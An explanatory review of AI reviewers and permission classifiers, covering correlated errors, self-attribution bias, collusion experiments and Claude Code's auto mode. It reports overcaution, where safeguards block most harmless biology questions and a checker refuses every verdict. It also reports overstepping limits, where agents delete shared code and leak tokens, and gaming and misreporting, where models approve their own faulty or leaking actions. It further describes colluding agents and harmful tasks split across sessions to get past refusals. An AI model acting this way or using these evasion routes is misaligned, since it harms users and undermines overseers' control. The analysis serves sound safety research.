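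An agent or user could also spread a plan over several sessions so that no reviewer sees all of it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) cites an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues that tested this. Models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of harmful tasks when they saw the whole task, but 5.5% to 16.6% when the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate session. Franco and Gershenson also prove more generally that agents which are provably safe on their own can be unsafe as a group.

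### What no filter can guarantee

Franco and Gershenson's main result applies even to a reviewer that sees everything. They consider agents that can write and run any program, and call a program dangerous if it behaves the same way as a known dangerous program, however different its code looks.

An agent could be built to run a program *p* and, if *p* ever finishes, run a dangerous program. This agent is unsafe exactly when *p* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish, so no procedure can determine for every such agent whether it is safe.

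Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question is answerable in principle. Franco and Gershenson show that under these limits it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method is fast enough in the worst case.

Restraint is still possible under these results. The theorem rules out a filter that always reaches a verdict and never makes either kind of mistake. A filter can still refuse every program it can't verify, which would bring its miss rate to zero but cause many false blocks. A shield avoids the problem because its designers first reduce the environment to a finite model small enough to check. This is easier for a water tank than for an agent with a programming language and an internet connection.

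*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) challenges divided designs more directly. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a language model face serious computational barriers, whether they check prompts or responses. For example, if a model can read a coded request that the filter can't decode, the filter can't tell whether the request is harmful. The paper concludes that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment.

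That conclusion is broader than the result. The barriers show that there are harmful requests such a filter can't reliably catch, but not how common they are in ordinary use. They also apply only to filters that use the model from outside, so a restraining part that could inspect the goal-pursuing part's internal computations might avoid them.

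## Experiments on AI models that review AI models

Mathematical limits on filters don't determine how well the reviewers companies can build today perform. Many of these reviewers are language models, and sometimes the same model acts as both agent and reviewer. Researchers have measured how often such models miss one another's mistakes and whether they judge some sources more leniently than others.

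### What shared errors cost

A second reviewer helps less the more its errors overlap with the first one's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for this. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors, then

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

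The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. When both miss rates are 10%, the overlap is 1% + ρ × 9%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The formula also applies to an agent and its reviewer. Suppose the agent mistakes 10% of harmful actions for harmless ones, and these are the only harmful actions it proposes. A reviewer that misses 10% of all harmful actions, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's, would let through 55% of the harmful actions the agent proposes. A test on a random sample of harmful actions would measure the reviewer's miss rate as 10%, because the agent would never have proposed most of the actions in that sample.

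A reviewer might approve a harmful action because it makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews, favours that model or colludes with it. These causes need different remedies.

| Cause | Why the reviewer approves | How to detect it | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistake | It misjudges the action as the agent did, and would do so whoever proposed it | Compare both models' errors on the same cases | A more accurate reviewer, or one with other information |
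| Favouritism | It is more lenient because of where the action came from | Keep the action the same and change its source | A fresh context, hidden names, a reviewer from another model family |
| Collusion | It recognizes the harm but approves to serve a joint aim | Keep the action the same and change what the reviewer gains | Separate rewards, no memory, no private channel |

### Different models, same mistakes

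*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

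The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a correlation in the sense of the formula. But it matters when a reviewer checks an answer against its own, because such a reviewer will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Voting does little to correct such errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

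Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so giving each model a veto would not have helped with those items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

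Many items are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" are reasonable disagreements with the majority. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family.

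The formula explains why the benefit is small. For two reviewers with 10% miss rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one reviewer's miss rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose finding some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both reviewers about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that at least 11% were false. It can't detect the error when both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

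### A different reviewer or a better one

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two coding models review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it. The table gives the share of final solutions that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
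|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Difference between the models does not seem to be what mattered most, because only one of the two mixed pairs did well. Claude's review fixed 26 of Codex's failures and broke five working solutions, while Codex's review fixed three of Claude's failures and broke 13. A reviewer with only a veto could not have broken the code, but it might have rejected working solutions.

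Having a different model do one of the reviews can still help catch errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may be due as much to the outside model's ability as to the difference between the models. The study is small, and Song has no raw outputs for the same-model reviews.

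*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code without knowing which model had written them. Half were faulty solutions that a coding agent had submitted as finished, and the other half were correct solutions to the same requests, each written by the same model as its faulty counterpart. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code (their miss rate), and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code (their false-block rate).

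The faulty code in this test had errors that its author missed, which makes it harder to judge than a random sample of faulty code. It is also the kind of code a reviewer has to catch in practice.

Information from outside the models was more useful than a second opinion. Coding agents completed 51% of chains of 20 requests in which each request built on the last. This rose to 59% when hidden tests ran after each request and the agent, if it failed, was told only that verification had failed and allowed one repair.

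*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports better results on a different task. The best agent named 71.9% of known bugs among its top five findings. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs (a share set by the benchmark's design), and the agent and humans together caught 82.1%. They would have caught 86% if their errors had been independent, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.17. This is well below the 0.39 that Kohli found between models, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Finding bugs in code known to contain them is also easier than deciding whether code is faulty at all.

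### When the reviewer judges its own action

So far, the main problem has been that reviewers miss bad actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) tested whether a model that can recognize a bad action still does so when the action is its own. They varied where an action appeared in the conversation, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

In the baseline, a user presents the action in a fresh context and asks for a rating from 0 to 10. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

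One experiment used real software problems with tests that check whether a proposed fix, or patch, works. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

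| Where the patch appears | AUROC | Pairs ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| Model's previous turn | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so the bias was strongest where a reviewer was most needed.

In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues told the model to write insecure code through instructions hidden in code files and disguised as comments from the software's maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model obeyed. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work.

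Some ratings also showed extreme reversals. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

Simply telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Whatever the attribution, the patch was still something a user had submitted for review. In the biased formats, the conversation includes the model writing the patch, so a harsh rating would conflict with what it has just done. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to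 behave as coherent agents may contribute to the bias, but they have not established the mechanism.

Developers can easily miss this problem because they often test reviewers on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented them as its own. Suppose a developer approves every patch rated 7 or higher because only 2% of the failing patches in the fixed set score that well. If the model rates its own failing patches two points higher, those that deserved a 5 or 6 will also pass. A realistic test therefore has to use actions the reviewer has just generated, in the format used in deployment.

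The simplest remedy is to move the action into a fresh context. This takes more compute, because the reviewer can no longer reuse the computation from the agent's conversation. The experiments used short, simple tasks and models that developers have since replaced, so the size of the bias in long sessions with current agents is uncertain.

Song found that reviewing in a new session made little difference. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, the model got 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in its original one. The errors were planted, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes, which may explain why the bias hardly appeared.

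A fresh context doesn't remove every disadvantage of self-review. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, working in a fresh context and without knowing which of six models had written each answer. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing. The models may have been repeating their mistakes, since a model that finds an argument convincing when writing it is likely to find it convincing when reviewing it.

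### Leniency within the family

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This gap ranged from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced it by 0.09 positions, which fits the small effect of stated authorship in Khullar and colleagues' experiment.

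Each comparison concerns a single answer, so a model does not look biased just for writing good answers. But the physicians' review is incomplete, so the results show that the judges' preferences differ, not which judge is right. Judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes answers the judges wrote themselves.

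In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much models favor answers from their own model family. To separate this from a model's preference for its own text, they never let a model judge itself. They collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. After they adjusted for differences in quality, each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from other judges.

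Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Word fragments in text from the judge's own model family were about twice as predictable to it, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This is a statistical association, and a smaller family effect remained. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

If familiarity is the main cause, hiding the agent's name will not help, because the agent's style will remain. Rewriting proposals in a standard form might help, and designs that require the agent to submit a structured intent already do something similar. But these experiments concern preferences between answers, and a reviewer that prefers prose from its own model family will not necessarily approve harmful actions by models in that family.

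### Regard for other models

A reviewer might also favour an agent out of something like concern for it. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define *welfare regard* as a tendency to consider, for another's own sake, whether one's actions will help or hurt it. They looked for behaviour consistent with this in five models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

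The study used seven settings. In one, a model has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and another agent can't run anything unless the model gives up some slots. In another, a subagent receives abusive comments on its code, and the model can comfort it or report the reviewer. Averaged over the seven settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27% to 32%. Claude and Gemini showed more of it toward models from their own families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse.

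Cassel and colleagues gave some agents false labels to test whether Claude was responding to the other agent's name or to its behaviour. In a resource-sharing setting, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51% of sessions when it was labelled Opus 4.8, but with the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% when it was labelled GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect, while the agent's actual model did not. Claude rarely mentioned the label in its explanations. It usually said that sharing with supposed relatives was efficient, and that it didn't share with others because it was focusing on its task.

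Names therefore had a large effect on sharing, although they hardly affected the ratings of patches or medical answers, possibly because a rating concerns a piece of text, whereas sharing concerns a partner who stands to gain or lose. A reviewer with a veto both judges an action and decides whether another agent's work can go ahead. Hiding that agent's identity is an easy precaution against bias in the second task.

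The evidence about reviewers themselves is weak. In one setting, Claude monitored conversations and could intervene when one agent abused another, but the gap between its own model family and others did not replicate there. The study also does not establish a link between regard and collusion, or show that concern for the other agent caused the behaviour.

In three of the monitored conversations, Claude always intervened to help if this left fewer than three others unreviewed, but it did so less often as that number rose toward 200. If a reviewing model cared about the agent it reviews, that would matter for the theory of veto-trading, because it would give the restraining part of the system an interest that no designer had intended.

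### Collusion without messages

The closest experiment on collusion comes from markets. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two copies of a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 act as competing sellers. They set prices in each of 300 rounds and cannot send each other messages. Each unit costs $1 to make. If both sellers charge $1.473, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Their joint profit is highest when both charge $1.925. The researchers measure collusion by *profit gain*, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

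The sellers started near the competitive price. Over 20 runs, the results were as follows.

| Instruction or safeguard | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| The same, and told that their behaviour will be monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximize profit, with a "warden" that can impose fines | $1.64 | 0.39 |

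The instruction to avoid collusion raised prices almost to the monopoly level, which left customers worse off. The sellers' profit gain still fell, because they priced badly. Such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

The warden, another copy of the sellers' model, is the closest equivalent to a restraining part. It made almost no difference, since the drop from 0.44 to 0.39 is well within the margin of error. The result does not show whether the warden joined the collusion to keep prices high or was simply bad at setting fines.

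The researchers also tested whether a reviewer could detect collusion by reading the sellers' reasoning. They altered the sellers' internal activations to make the sellers more competitive or more collusive, which moved the profit gain from 0.01 to 0.78. A judge model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion between 32% and 34% throughout, and none of the seven judge models they tried tracked the change. This is one argument for hiding the agent's own words from its reviewer. However, the reasoning did change significantly when the prompt openly told the sellers to collude.

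The sellers may not have been colluding. When the researchers described the same task in purely mathematical symbols, the sellers charged $2.83, far above even the monopoly price, and earned less than they would have by competing, so poor calculation can also raise prices. If two copies of one model both overprice by the same modest amount, they will earn more than competitors would without coordinating, so a shared mistake can raise profits as collusion would.

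The sellers also differ from a proposer and its reviewer because both sellers profit directly from higher prices. A reviewer has a comparable incentive only if its training or reward gives it a share in the proposer's success. Communication may also make collusion easier. Cassel and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic in which groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" when given a private channel. The arrangement that most needs testing is a proposer and a reviewer that meet repeatedly, share a reward and can remember each other's past decisions.

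## Restraining systems in daily use

One system that pairs a proposer with a reviewer is already in wide use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and originally asked the user to approve most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic added *auto mode*, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or refuses actions in the user's place. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, warned that the classifier might let some risky actions through and block some harmless ones. Auto mode has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

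Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company that led to the design. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The agents were trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes rather than agents with hidden goals.

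### What the classifier receives

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project folder without the classifier's review, because reading changes nothing and version control lets the user inspect edits. The classifier reviews all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start other agents.

For each action, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls*, the exact commands the agent has run or wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the outputs of earlier commands, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. Xiang's gates, by contrast, read a justification that the planning model wrote. Reviewing actions in a separate context should also limit the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues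 measured.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with two other sets of inputs. Adding the agent's explanations and the command outputs made it worse on a set of overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Withholding outputs from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it. The agent and classifier may also share weights as well as inputs. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and users could run the agent on the same model, though in a separate context.

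A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Without these limits, an agent could keep trying until a reviewer with a nonzero miss rate approved an unsafe action.

Agents that delegate work need an extra check. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so a classifier watching only the second agent would treat every task as something the user had requested. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when it is delegated and can refuse it. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

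*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated. Designers who rely on separation to prevent collusion therefore have to check that the agents stay separated while the system runs.

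### A second stage that can only lift blocks

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If the filter passes the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026.

| | False-block rate, 10,000 real actions by employees | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
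|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can lift a block but never add one. It can therefore reduce overreach but not misses, which it may increase. An action needs the approval of only one stage, so the two stages do not act as two vetoes, and together they are more permissive than the filter alone.

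The reasoning stage distinguishes mistaken blocks from correct ones. Judging by the figures, it lifted about 95% of the filter's mistaken blocks but about 11% of its correct blocks on overeager actions.

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

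In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

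### Most blocks fall on harmless actions

As with Xiang's drift check, dangerous actions are so rare that most blocks are mistaken, even at a false-block rate of 0.4%. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, this time with the March rates. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
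| Dangerous actions let through | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 99% | 83% |

With both stages, about five blocks in six fall on harmless actions. With the filter alone, nearly all of them would.

The table also shows the tradeoff in adding the reasoning stage, which spares about 8,100 harmless actions but lets through about ten more dangerous ones, or roughly 780 false blocks avoided for each extra miss. Adding the stage makes sense if a miss does less harm than 780 false blocks. A false block usually means one retry, so the tradeoff looks good when a miss would lose an afternoon's work, and much less good when it would lose a customer database. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the stage would avoid only about 77 false blocks per extra miss. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes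 infrastructure.

The same arithmetic applies to customer reports. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal, which the article treats as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 reviewed actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Gusto's figure therefore does not show how many of the refused actions were dangerous.

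### People who approve everything

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. For the August article, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat.

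The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier allowed, but 110 got past both. Having testers review everything the classifier allowed would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The testers added little because they approved almost everything. Shared mistakes explain little of this, since the correlation between the two sets of errors was only about 0.09.

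They worked in an unfamiliar test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may do better on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier than the borderline cases in the March sample. The article gives no false-block rate for this comparison, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

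Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they do exercise judgement when a question is infrequent and concerns something they care about. Someone who rarely sees a permission request could read it more carefully, so the human fallback in auto mode may be more useful than the testers' results suggest, though Anthropic's figures do not measure this.

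Many users were already avoiding the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Some of the unchecked sessions may have run on isolated machines, where turning off the checks is reasonable. But overall, users seem to have been reacting to restraint that was too burdensome. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely.

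How well a checker protects users depends on its miss rate and on how often they keep it on. Suppose a strict checker stops 95% of dangerous actions, but users switch it off in a quarter of sessions because of its false blocks. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, it stops about 71% of them overall. A more lenient checker that stops 85%, and that users switch off in only 5% of sessions, stops about 81%. Reducing false blocks can therefore make the whole system safer even though it raises the checker's miss rate.

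### When the user has not said what is allowed

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates than Anthropic reported. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable level of risk were not. Of the actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Across all actions that changed something, the miss rate was 81.0%, because more than a third of those actions never reached the classifier and so could not be vetoed.

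*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same tasks. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%), a difference that chance could easily produce. It missed the other 13 out-of-scope actions (54%), but with so few actions, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 35% to 72%. Codex missed 93% and Qwen Code 80%.

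These results do not contradict the 17%, because the tasks are ambiguous by design. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the user never says this in the request. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules that were neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

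Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The table covers all 143 out-of-scope actions and the authorized ones.

| Checker | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
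| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, whereas moving a threshold lowers one but raises the other. When the three agents redid the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. The agent and its checker had been making the same mistake because they lacked the same information. However, the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and users' own instructions often won't be.

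A stronger checker did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten of 24 to one. But the new model declined to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a refusal. In another set of 224 authorized actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

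Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its checker rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run where the scope was stated, the checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized and medium-risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. It had detected that the actions were outside the limit but weighed this against the expected harm, as a penalty would.

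The experiment also measured the effect of hiding command outputs. A common checking procedure run on several models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when the scope was stated but the outputs were hidden, and 4% when the outputs were included. A cancellation command may contain only a job number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier output. Anthropic removes outputs because they may contain hostile text, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

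A checker can avoid some of this conflict by getting facts from a source other than the agent, as Goujon recommends. Anthropic took this approach after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples. The classifier now receives facts such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

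In another test in the August article, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with hostile instructions in outside content. None succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off. The classifier therefore had almost nothing left to stop, and the result is weak evidence of its effectiveness. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without review and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

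### Classifiers that refuse harmless questions

Other restraining parts check users' requests to a model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests whose answers could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A less capable Claude model answers the flagged requests, which is milder than refusing them.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct triggers, so it is not a false-block rate. It also doesn't show how unevenly the triggers are spread among users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and the safeguards triggered in all of theirs and no others, the average would be 2%, but no biologist could use the model for work.

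Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The classifier blocked a "safety margin" of requests that fell between clearly harmless and potentially dangerous, even though they were very probably harmless. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. If so, even thousands of false blocks for each dangerous request missed could be reasonable, though legitimate biologists would bear most of the burden.

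In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session from the cybersecurity safeguards. These are the latest figures in Anthropic's announcements, and both are relative reductions. An 85% reduction could mean the share of harmless questions blocked fell from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%.

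Part of the reduction in cybersecurity interventions came from Anthropic allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards blocked. Allowing a previously blocked category of requests lowers the number of interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on the weaker Opus 5. If a better goal-pursuing part makes each miss by the restraining part more harmful, the restraining part has to become more accurate to keep false blocks from increasing.

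Users can respond by switching to another model, much as developers switched off permission checks. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, reports in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The safeguards also hindered outside evaluation. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organizations could not fully test the model, which had a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark.

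Anthropic's other remedy is to vary the restraint by user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine. Vetting lowers the share of requests that are malicious. If that share falls a hundredfold, a classifier with the same error rates prevents a hundredth as much harm for each false block, so a looser threshold makes sense.

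### A veto and a power to act

Auto mode can refuse a command but cannot issue one of its own. A mistaken refusal usually prevents something useful from happening. A safety component that can act can also mistakenly take actions that nobody proposed.

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had such a component, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was pitched steeply up. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

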